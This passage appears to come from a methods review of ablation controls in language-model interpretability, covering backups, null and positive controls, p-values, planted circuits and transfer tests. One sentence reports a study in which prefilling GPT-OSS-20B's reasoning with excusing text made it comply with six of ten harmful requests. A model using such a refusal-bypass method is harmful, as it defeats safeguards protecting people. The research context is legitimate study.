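Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tested for redundancy in four models that distinguish people from things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by a thing or an event. They measured this distinction by taking the average logit of several hundred nouns for people and subtracting the average for several hundred nouns for things.

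For each model, they ranked the connections between components and kept the fewest top-ranked connections needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.85. This took 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. The behaviour depended heavily on a few of them. Ablating the top 20 reduced faithfulness to 0.056 or less in every model, while no other set of 20 that they tried reduced it below 0.58.

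Punzo and colleagues then deleted each circuit from its model and ran the same discovery method on the remaining connections. If a separate, compact backup had existed, the new search could have found a circuit that restored much of the behaviour. The best new circuit in any model had a faithfulness of about 0.0004. When they deleted only the top 20 connections and searched again, the best circuit reached 0.056.

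This is good evidence against a second compact circuit that works independently of the first. Punzo and colleagues caution that a backup might appear only with different data or a different measure of success, or might be spread over a much larger set of connections. Their experiment also does not rule out several kinds of redundancy that a search for an independent circuit would miss.

The deleted circuits may already have contained the backups. The circuit in GPT-2 small had 1,342 connections, enough to include more than one route to the same result. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit includes both the name movers and their backups, so deleting it would remove both.

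Second, a backup may depend on the same input as the part it replaces. The connection from the input to the first MLP block was among the most important in the animacy circuits, and the information that distinguishes "inspected" from "flooded" is available at that stage. Suppose two later groups of units can each use this information to favour a person or a thing. Deleting the early connection would disable both groups, and the new search would find nothing, even though either group could replace the other. An experimenter could test for this by leaving the early connections intact, removing only the late units that favour one kind of noun, and using conditional co-ablation to look for other units whose effects grow.

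Redundancy can also exist within a component. Two groups of neurons in the same MLP block could do the same job, but ablating the whole block would remove both. Gong and colleagues' main tests used whole heads, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so neither could have detected this.

Because of these possibilities, one failed search cannot rule out redundancy. But a researcher could dismiss any unwelcome null result by appealing to a backup that nobody has found. The explanation becomes testable once the researcher names the units that might be compensating. If they are, removing them together with the original units should reduce performance by more than the sum of the separate losses, as it did for the name movers and their backups. Without such a result, redundancy is only one possible explanation. For instance, removing Li and Subramani's neuron circuit for IOI probably left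 accuracy unchanged because the circuit did not include the units that select the name.

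## What a null control must hold fixed

A null control is an ablation that should have no specific effect on the task, so it measures how much damage to expect from removing units regardless of their function. If removing the circuit does more harm than the control, any difference between the two ablations could be the cause. For example, the control may remove fewer units, units in other layers, or less active units.

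Each kind of control removes one rival explanation and leaves others open.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes | What it shows if the effect survives |
|---|---|---|
| Random units, equal in number | Removing that many units always does this much harm | The chosen units matter more than typical ones |
| Random units of the same type, in the same layers | Units of that type or at that depth matter more to every task | The chosen units matter more than their neighbours |
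| Random units with similar activations | Silencing active units always disturbs the model | The harm depends on which units go silent, not just on how active they were |
| Other units whose removal does equal damage | Any equally serious damage has the same consequences | The consequences depend on which units are missing |
| The same units, with values from other inputs | The model needs the units' usual output, whatever the input | The units carry information that differs between inputs |
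| The same analysis on a model with random weights | The method finds a "circuit" in any network | The result depends on what the model has learned |

### Size, type and position

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared one set of heads with random sets of equal size and with random sets from the same layers. GPT-2 small had to continue a repeated sequence of four words, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads on 100 examples and picked the five that most lowered the log-probability of the right word. On 100 new examples, removing one of these five heads lowered that log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind reached 0.412.

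This result is less informative than it looks, because the ranking of the heads hardly changed between the two halves of the data (correlation 0.974). The five heads whose removal did the most damage in one half were therefore almost certain to rank near the top in the other. Heads chosen this way would have a larger effect than random heads in any model whose heads reliably differ in importance. Huang also calculated each set's effect by removing its heads one at a time and averaging the results, so two heads that back each other up would score near zero whether they were in the chosen set or the control.

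To test whether the five heads are specific to copying, Huang subtracted the harm that ablating them did to simple arithmetic from the harm it did to copying. The difference was 0.139, and about 8% of random sets scored at least as high. In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. The heads had passed the controls for size and layer, but the larger run did not support the claim that they were specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the heads that Huang selected passed all three tests.

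No control can correct an ablation that removes the wrong thing. A transformer mixes the outputs of a layer's heads through a matrix, the output projection, before adding them to the residual stream. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. Random sets ablated with the same code would have the same fault.

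### Activation and damage

A control set of the right size in the right layers may do little harm because its units are rarely active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem well in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by adding the direction of an unrelated concept to its residual stream at every token. In 3.8% of responses, the model wrote something like "wait, that's not right", started again and gave a better answer.

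McKenzie and colleagues looked for sparse autoencoder features that respond differently to an answer depending on whether it follows its own question or another one. They found 26, and zeroing them reduced the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. As a control, they drew three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly, and reran the experiment with the same prompts and random seeds. The rate was 4.2% when they zeroed these sets instead, so zeroing 26 features with that level of activity is not enough to explain the fall.

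The effect also appeared on 20 prompts about new subjects, where ablation reduced the 5.0% self-correction rate by 30% to 45%. However, about half of the 26 features respond more to on-topic text, and removing either half reduced self-correction. McKenzie and colleagues therefore claim only that the set contributes to self-correction, not that it detects off-topic text.

The match may also have been imperfect in the off-topic passages that preceded a correction, where it mattered most. They matched the features on responses without steering, but the 26 features were 4.4 times as active in those passages as in responses without a correction. If the control features were less active there, zeroing them removed less.

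Matching on one property can leave another uncontrolled. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of Gemma 4 31B, ablating one attention head did 2.8 times as much harm as ablating heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with similarly large output-projection weights. These weights affect how strongly a head writes to the residual stream. The head may be unremarkable apart from its large weights. But training may also have made the weights large because what the head writes is important, in which case matching on them removes part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

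Matching by damage serves a different purpose. It makes the control as harmful as the ablation being tested, then compares the two on some other effect. Gong and colleagues used it to show that the backups in the IOI circuit respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any loss of similar severity.

### Twelve neurons without question-specific content

All the controls so far compare the chosen units with other units. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) describes a group of neurons that passed such a comparison and several other checks, even though there was no evidence that the group carried information about the question.

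Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers, all with large effects when set to zero, and then tried other replacement values.

| Intervention | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | −27% |
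| Set 12 random neurons to zero | 0% |
| Give the 12 neurons their values from another question with the same right letter | 0% |
| Give them their values from a question with the other right letter | +1% |
| Give them their average over other capital questions | 0% |

The group had passed every check before Yavuz tried values from other questions. The effects of the 12 neurons added up almost perfectly, with no interaction between any pair. Yavuz measured every subset of the group, and those that did the most harm on one question also did the most harm on rephrasings of it. The same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. One neuron was the strongest of the 12 on every question, even when the two options changed places.

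This is because these neurons hardly change from one question to the next. Their activations typically had a size of 2.53 but differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. Setting a neuron to zero therefore changes it about 20 times as much as giving it its value from another question. If the margin responds in proportion and zeroing the neurons reduces it by 27%, using their values from another question would reduce it by little more than 1%.

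A constant signal can pass all the other checks. Yavuz chose the neurons because zeroing them does harm, so zeroing them was likely to do more harm than zeroing random neurons. If each neuron sends a fixed amount to later layers, and those layers respond roughly in proportion, the effects of zeroing each neuron will add up. The effect will also transfer to new questions, because zeroing removes the same amount each time. The model answers worse without the signal, even though the signal is nearly the same whether the answer is Paris or Rome.

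Replacing neurons' values with those from another input sometimes changes the answer. In a second study, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing 12 selected neurons typically reduced the margin by 131% of its original size, enough to reverse the answer. Giving them values from a different question reduced it by 137%. The control can therefore detect neurons whose values affect the answer.

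Yavuz's paper is a single-author preprint, and the first study covers one small model, 20 questions and one random set per question. It changed the neurons only at the last token of the prompt. All the replacement values came from questions about capitals, so the neurons could still carry something those questions share, such as their topic or the fact that the answer must be a letter. Values from arithmetic questions in the same two-option format would help separate these possibilities.

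### How many random sets are enough

Suppose that a circuit is no different from the N random sets that serve as its control. Each of the N + 1 sets is then equally likely to do the most damage, so the circuit will come first with a probability of 1/(N + 1). If k random sets do at least as much damage as the circuit, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1).

With five random sets, p cannot be lower than 1/6, or 0.17. The minimum is 0.05 with 19 sets and 0.01 with 99. Huang's value of 0.001 is the lowest that 1,000 sets allow. Testing many circuits requires more sets than testing one. An experimenter who tests 20 circuits and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive can require p to be 0.0025 or less for each, which takes at least 399 random sets.

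Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads whose attention tends to be sharply focused on the same inputs. In each of five tests, spread over three models, Xu ablated one group and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size. A group passes this "closure" test if ablating it worsens the model's predictions on three measures, at least one of those measures clearly stands out from the random sets, and at most one random set raises the loss (the model's prediction error) as much. The limit of one random set is lenient, because a group no different from the random sets would rank first or second out of six a third of the time.

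Four of the five groups passed, two in OLMo 1B and two in Pythia 1B. Removing each of these groups raised the loss more than removing any of its five controls, which gives each a p-value of 0.17. In the fifth test, on OLMoE, removing the group lowered the loss. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least four of the five groups ranking first by chance would be about 0.003. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that the clustering method tends to find important heads, though the evidence for any one group is weak.

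Xu relies more on z-scores, which divide the difference between the group and the average control by the standard deviation of the controls. In OLMo 1B, ablating one group raised the loss by 1.85 and gave a z-score of 1.8. Ablating another raised it by 1.44 and gave a z-score of 36. The controls' standard deviation was 0.69 in the first test and 0.043 in the second. Xu warns that the score of 36 partly reflects this small standard deviation and does not mean the second effect was larger.

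The controls for the two tests may also have come from different ranges of layers. In the test with the score of 1.8, Xu drew them from the same layer as the group. For the test with the score of 36, Xu describes them only as random sets of ten heads, and the general procedure allows heads from any layer. All ten heads in the group were in the first two layers, so the higher score may partly reflect the importance of early layers.

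Five controls also give only a rough estimate of the spread. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray raised this problem about small control groups in neuropsychology. If damage from random sets follows a bell curve, a z-score from five controls must exceed about 2.3 to be significant at the 5% level. In three of the four passes, the z-score for loss was between 1.8 and 2.1, although z-scores for other measures were sometimes much higher.

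Using a single random set is riskier still. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), an earlier paper by Xu, reports one random set per test and then checks eight more in each model. In OLMo 1B, the results varied by about one percentage point and the original set was typical. But in Pythia 1B, the apparent effect of removing random heads depended mostly on which heads the experimenter drew.

More test questions cannot make up for too few random sets. McKenzie and colleagues scored almost 4,900 responses in each condition. If the responses are independent, the fall from 3.8% to 2.8% is about 2.8 standard errors, so chance variation between responses probably doesn't explain it. But with only three random sets, they cannot get a p-value below 0.25 when testing whether these 26 features differ from others that are equally active.

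The formula for p also assumes that the experimenter did not choose the circuit because ablating it hurt performance on the same questions. Testing on new questions removes part of this bias. The experimenter can also repeat the whole analysis, including the search, on a model that cannot contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, recommends comparing the results with those from the same architecture with random weights. Its title refers to a study that found apparent brain responses to photographs in a dead salmon because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. Xu ran a control similar to the random-weight comparison on Pythia 1B at the first step of its training. Ablating heads that would later attend to the first token did no more harm than ablating random ones.

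### Tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned several claims about circuits into null hypotheses.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The chance that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit is below 90% | Reject it |
| Partial necessity | The chance that removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random circuit is at most 90% | Reject it |
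| Minimality | Each connection matters more than at least 90% of random connections added to the circuit | Fail to reject it for every connection |
| Independence | The model's scores without the circuit are unrelated to the intact model's scores on the same inputs | Fail to reject it |

A circuit needs positive evidence to pass the tests for sufficiency and partial necessity. Shi and colleagues compared the circuit with 100 random circuits at the 5% level, so it had to beat at least 96 of them. With fewer than 29 random circuits, a circuit could not pass even if it beat them all. For minimality and independence, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the desired property, so a circuit can pass because the test was too weak to find a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens for independence.

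The tests covered six circuits from earlier research. Two were synthetic, made by compiling short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit was known. The other four were the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences in a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit that completes variable names.

| Test | Synthetic | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
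|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | unclear |
| Partial necessity, against connections outside the circuit | not reported | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Partial necessity, against connections from the whole model | not reported | pass | pass | pass | fail |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. Shi and colleagues list it as a pass in their main text, but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections stand out from random ones. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit could also be removed without reducing its faithfulness. All four circuits failed a test of whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other. The IOI circuit came closest to passing, outperforming the full model on 24% of inputs.

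The result of the sufficiency test depends on the size of the random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, while the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Larger random circuits are more likely to contain the whole candidate circuit. If only the candidate matters, the fraction of random circuits that are as faithful as the candidate should be about the same as the fraction that contain it. By this standard, the induction circuit did better than the docstring circuit, although their sufficiency results looked similar.

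In a necessity test, removing a large enough random circuit should do more harm than removing the candidate, because it removes more of the model. Shi and colleagues found this with zero ablation. But when they instead substituted values from inputs with altered names or dates, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more harm than removing the entire model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same for the IOI heads. The size of a random set therefore does not always predict how much damage removing it will do.

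### Whether one control can be enough

Yavuz concludes that a random control is necessary but not sufficient, and wants researchers to add values from other inputs. Xu relies on the comparison with random heads to confirm a circuit. They disagree partly because they make different claims. Xu defines a circuit as a group of components whose removal degrades the relevant behaviour, and a large enough set of well-matched random controls can show that a group meets this definition. Yavuz's 12 neurons might pass such a test too. The test cannot establish that units carry particular information or serve only one task, as Huang's heads and Li and Subramani's component circuits show.

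If a single control had to match everything, including number, type, layer, activation and weights, suitable units would soon run out, as MLP blocks did for Li and Subramani's Addition circuits. Strict matching can also remove a real effect, as it may have done for the head in *Borrowed Geometry*. And comparing the chosen units with others, however similar, doesn't test whether the chosen units' values matter.

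Replacing the units' activations with values from other inputs is not enough by itself either. It can show that the units carry information that varies between inputs, but random units in the same layers might carry just as much. It also leaves intact any signal that is the same on every input, even if the task depends on that signal.

Compiled models like those of Shi and colleagues could help settle the dispute, because the experimenter knows the correct circuit. An experimenter could add some units that send a constant signal the output depends on, and others that carry varying information for several tasks, then try each control on the added units and on the true circuit. If only the true circuit passed one of the controls, that control would be enough for that kind of model. But if the constant units passed the random control and the shared units passed the control that uses values from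 other inputs, researchers would also need to compare across tasks before calling a circuit specific.

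## What a positive control must show

If a model answers as many questions correctly after an ablation as before, the ablated units may play no part in the task, or the test may be unable to detect their role. A null control cannot distinguish these possibilities. The experimenter needs a positive control, which means running the same test on a case where an effect certainly exists and checking that the test finds it. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes software for analysing DNA sequences, applies this logic by planting an artificial signal in real data. A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found a planted signal of similar size to the one being sought.

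### Three ways to miss a real effect

An ablation test can miss a real effect because the intervention did not change the activation, the measure could not detect the damage, or the method cannot find that kind of mechanism.

The experimenter can check the intervention by reading the activation back. Huang's tests confirm that the ablation zeroes only the chosen head and that undoing it restores the model's original output exactly. Checking that the predictions change is not enough, because the faulty code that Huang found also changed them but left the chosen head's output intact.

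A measure can fail to show an effect because it is already near its maximum. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an experiment on how models refuse harmful requests. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B's activations with those from a matched request consistently changed the model's moral judgment, but changed its tendency to refuse in no consistent direction. The replacement therefore worked, and the refusal measure was at fault because the model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson calculated from saved results that no feasible number of extra requests would have settled the question.

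A method may detect effects in one layer and miss them in another, even if the intervention and the measure both work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether removing a concept's feature harms the prediction of that concept more than other predictions. As a positive control, it removes the direction of activity along which the concept's logit rises fastest.

| Model and layer | Control detected | Control harmed the concept less than other predictions |
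|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160m, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |

A null result in layer 8 of the smaller model is therefore more informative than one in layer 4. The positive control failed in layer 8 of the larger model, where removing a direction that should have mattered to the concept usually did more harm elsewhere. The 7% detection rate therefore can't be used to estimate the test's sensitivity.

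A positive control with a planted effect of known size avoids relying on a direction that may not matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses one to test a method that estimates how steeply a model's loss rises along a direction. The method returned 4.00 for a planted direction where the loss grew as the fourth power of distance, and 2.00 for one where it grew as the square. It then returned about 2 for every real direction, and the researchers knew from the planted directions that it could have returned a different value.

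### The spared task

When an ablation damages task A but not task B, the result for B is a null result and needs its own positive control. That control is another ablation of similar size that damages B on the same measure. A double dissociation includes one, because its second ablation damages B and spares A.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives an example with six kinds of question. In Llama-3-8B, ablating five heads chosen for questions about digits, such as whether a number is odd, lowered the log-probability of the right answer to those questions by 0.545. No other kind of question lost more than 0.014. When Quirke ablated five heads chosen for each of the other kinds, that kind lost between 0.166 and 1.206, so ablating five heads could impair all of them. The evidence is weakest for arithmetic, where the loss of 0.166 cuts the probability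 of the right answer by only about 15%.

The positive control must remove about as much of the model as the ablation under study. If B fails only when half the model is removed, we still don't know whether the test would detect the loss of five heads.

### How large a loss can pass unseen

If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

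With 200 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points. If the intact and ablated models answer different sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 4 points. The observed difference must then exceed about 8 points to be significant at the 5% level. A true drop of 8 points would reach significance only about half the time, and the true drop would have to be about 12 points for an 80% chance of detection. Quadrupling the number of questions halves these standard errors.

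Asking both models the same questions usually helps, because only the questions whose result changes contribute to the uncertainty. The standard error of the drop is then

√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n,

where "lost" counts questions that only the intact model answers correctly, and "gained" counts those that only the ablated model does. Suppose that an ablation loses 12 of 200 questions and gains 2. Accuracy falls by 5 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is significant. If it loses 30 and gains 20, accuracy also falls by 5 points, but the standard error is 3.5 and the drop could be chance.

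Margins can reveal smaller effects than accuracy can, because a margin can shrink even if the model still answers correctly. Suppose the margin falls by an average of 0.3 logits, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across questions. With 200 questions, the standard error is 0.07, so the fall is easy to detect. But a clear effect on margins may hardly affect behaviour. In one of Quirke's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, adding a direction to the residual stream moved the margin by 0.237 towards a different answer, but changed none of the answers on ten questions where the competing answers were close.

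When accuracy is near its ceiling, it can hide damage from an ablation, because the right answer can lose much of its lead and still come first. In Huang's copying task, GPT-2 small was almost always right, but the right word typically had a probability of only about 44%. An ablation could lower that probability a lot without affecting accuracy.

Floors are a more serious problem. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's 200 sums correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The log-probability of the right sum could still fall, but this wouldn't show damage to the model's ability to add, because it had none. Huang used arithmetic as the comparison task when testing whether five heads were specific to copying. The test could show that ablating the heads affects copying more than the scores for sums, but not that it leaves arithmetic intact.

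An experiment that finds no effect can still limit how large the effect could be. If an event happens in none of n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. That limit is 1.5% for 200 trials and 43% for seven. Reblitz-Richardson tried to make GPT-OSS-20B comply with seven harmful requests by starting its reasoning with text that excused them, but none of the attempts worked. In a later series that used texts of graded strength, the strong ones made it comply with six of ten requests.

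The limit therefore applies only to the intervention the experimenter tried. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which sets standards for claims about models' explanations of themselves, allows only the conclusion "not established" from a negative result, because the information may take a pathway the experiment did not test.

### Models with planted circuits

To check whether a method can find a circuit, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might calculate what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Its steps determine which components make up the correct circuit. But most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, unlike those in a trained model.

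Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic models by training new transformers to follow the compiled ones:

1. Assign each component of the compiled model's circuit to a component of the new transformer.
2. Replace the activations of matching components in both models with their values on another input, and train the new model to give the same output as the compiled one.
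3. Replace the activation of a component outside the circuit in the new model, and train the model to leave its output unchanged.
4. Train the new model to do the task without any replacement.

The collection has 86 models, including one with a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues use AUROC to score how well a method separates connections inside the circuit from those outside it. This is the same measure as the AUC that Gong and colleagues used for backups. On 16 models, ACDC, which tests connections by ablating them, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of ablation.

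Mueller and colleagues include a planted IOI model in MIB, but most of the benchmark consists of ordinary trained models, where nobody knows the correct circuit. For those models they measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes and plot the results as a curve. CPR is the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). Both rise if the circuits outperform the full model. For example, a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size gives a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5.

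The two kinds of test can disagree about a method. In this table, EAP is a version of EAP-IG that needs less computation because it calculates the rate of change at only one point.

| Method | AUROC, planted IOI circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
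| EAP with matched inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Replacing each connection in turn gave the best result in GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may explain some of its failures. EAP with averages did well on the planted circuit but poorly in GPT-2 small, perhaps because the CMD test replaced activations with values from matched inputs.

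Later methods have improved on some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several methods raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. This method's CMD for IOI was 0.04 or less in all four models, but 0.45 for colour questions in Llama 3.1, where EAP scored 0.09. The private test set has only 50 colour questions, so small differences on them mean little. None of the new methods has a reported score on the planted circuit.

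*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP has the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), CPR and CMD favour different methods across 12 combinations of model and task. The method with the higher CPR gets most of its advantage from circuits that outperform the full model. Its 1 − CMD scores total only 1.0, compared with 9.1 for the other method.

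In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) worked with planted circuits. They trained a network on known circuits and used it to predict circuits in other models. Its median AUROC on 16 new cases was 0.946, compared with 0.950 for a second method that they fitted to each case separately.

### Whether success carries over to trained models

Gupta and colleagues argue that their models are a worst-case test, so a method that can't find circuits in them won't find circuits in large language models. They also found that their models are more like ordinary trained models than compiled models are, both in the spread of their weights and in how accuracy changes when ACDC removes components.

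Failures in ranking circuits also occur in both kinds of model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, altered known or published circuits to make pairs of equal size. They then checked whether the more faithful circuit in each pair also gave the intact model's answer more often on new prompts. With resample ablation, the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs across four tasks in pretrained models, and in 0.7% to 16.3% across ten InterpBench tasks in planted models. With zero ablation, the highest rates were 53.4% in pretrained models and 70.2% in planted ones. A researcher who found this problem in planted models would have been right to expect it in trained ones.

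The case against using planted models as positive controls is that they lack much of what makes trained models difficult. They are small and each does one task, so a method never has to separate one circuit from many others. Their training also discourages backups, because if another component compensated for a replaced one, the output would no longer match the compiled model's and training would penalise it. A method can therefore succeed on every planted circuit and still miss redundancy. The known positives for redundancy are the documented backups in the IOI circuit.

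A method's failure on a planted circuit can also be misleading. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because of how they trained them, and this may handicap gradient-based methods. The planted circuit may also omit components that matter under some kinds of ablation. Step 3 allows components outside the circuit to send a constant signal, and zeroing those components affects the output. A method based on zero ablation might therefore select them and be penalized, even though the model uses them.

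Tan and colleagues know of no established way to prove that a circuit in a real-world transformer is correct, so researchers can't check directly whether success on planted circuits carries over to trained models. MIB's scores for trained models can't show this either, because they rely on faithfulness. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automatic methods had found in pretrained models, and the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Success on planted circuits is good evidence that a method can find a single circuit that has no backups. A failure is a reason to look for the cause before using the method elsewhere, but it does not always rule the method out.

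### Reversing an ablation and transferring a computation

Quirke's June 2026 study tested how far evidence about a head supports the claim that it carries a computation. The study used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The questions covered arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates and times, with factual questions as a control.

| Stage | What Quirke did | What success adds | What remains open |
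|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Zeroed the heads | The behaviour depends on the heads | What they contribute |
| Decodability | Trained classifiers on the heads' outputs | The outputs contain information about the task | Whether the model uses it |
| Reversal | Restored the normal outputs at some tokens only | When the model needs the heads | What it needs from them |
| Transfer | Moved the outputs to a prompt that asks for another computation | The outputs can determine which computation the model does | Whether they do so in other contexts |

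At the first stage, Quirke found five heads with a clearly selective effect in 13 of 18 combinations of model and question type. At the second stage, classifiers identified the question type from the outputs of such heads with 76% to 93% accuracy.

Reversal, which restores an ablated head's normal output, is a limited test. Restoring a single head at every token undoes the ablation, so full recovery is guaranteed. Restoring it only at the prompt's tokens is the same as ablating it only at the answer's tokens. Comparing recovery from restoring the head at prompt tokens and at answer tokens therefore shows where the model needs the head, but not what information the head carries. On questions about times, restoring Qwen's leading head at prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage, and restoring it at answer tokens repaired 6%. For the leading arithmetic head, the figures were 2% and 100%. That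 head probably does more to support the answer than to select the operation.

The time head passed the first three stages and failed the fourth. When Quirke moved the head's output from a question about adding hours to one about subtracting them, the log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 in the control, where the output came from another subtraction question, so the head's output was not specific to addition. Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads that the model needed mainly at prompt tokens, and none of them transferred a computation. In three cases the control produced a similar change, and in the other five the output had almost no effect or had an effect in the wrong direction. These tests covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation.

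These failures are null results, so they need a positive control. Quirke first used a function vector as the control, a direction calculated from worked examples and known to convey a task. Adding it to Qwen's residual stream raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unspecified. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at 0%. The head transfers also had to override an explicit request, so this control did not show that the method could detect a successful transfer.

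The second control did override a request, but in a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. Quirke trained three copies, one of which stored the choice of operation in a compact state. Changing that state made the copy switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. However, the state was in the residual stream, not in the output of an attention head.

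Quirke also tried to switch addition and subtraction inside longer expressions in Qwen, such as (a + b) × c, by adding a vector to the residual stream. The switch succeeded in none of 32 attempts in either direction, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 10.9%, below the 30% effect Quirke had chosen in advance to look for. In one direction, though, the intervention hardly changed the model's output, so the null result is weaker there. To show that the heads in the main experiment carry no transferable computation, Quirke would need to demonstrate that the same test detects a head in a trained model whose output is known to override an explicit request.

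## Is broad damage caused by the model's organisation or by the ablation?

An ablation may harm every task an experimenter tries because all the tasks use the ablated units. But an ablation also replaces the units' activations with other values, which later layers have to process. If those values disrupt the later layers, performance will also fall on tasks that don't depend on the units' information.

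### How an ablation can harm tasks that do not use the units' information

One way an ablation can cause broad damage is by removing a signal that hardly varies. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and the harm to the output is the squared difference between the replacement value and the normal value.

| Replacement | Average harm |
|---|---|
| Zero | (4² + 6²) / 2 = 26 |
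| The value from a random input | (0² + 2² + 2² + 0²) / 4 = 2 |
| The average, 5 | (1² + 1²) / 2 = 1 |

The unit's only information about the input is whether its activation is 4 or 6, and losing that information does 1 point of harm. The other 25 points of harm from zero ablation come from removing a baseline that is the same for every input. If later layers use the baseline on all tasks, removing it will harm performance on all of them. This is probably what happened with Yavuz's 12 neurons, which mattered only when set to zero.

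An ablation can also create a combination of activations that never occurred in training. In IOI, several heads signal which name is repeated. If the ablation replaces one head's output with its output from a sentence that repeats "Mary", while the others still signal "John", later layers get contradictory information. Training shaped how those layers respond to normal combinations, so they may respond erratically to this one and pass abnormal input to every layer after them. Mean ablation can cause the same problem, because the midpoint between the signals for two names may not be a signal the model ever uses.

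A third possibility is that the ablation disables attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. Many heads then attend to a sink, the marker at the start of the text, which contains no information about the question. Suppose a head gives the marker a score of 5 and each of ten words a score of 0. Weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the marker gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10), or 94% of the attention. If an ablation in an earlier layer lowers the marker's score to 0, the marker gets 9% and the ten words share the other 91%. The head now writes a mixture of irrelevant words into the residual stream. If many heads lose their sink at once, the model will do worse at almost everything.

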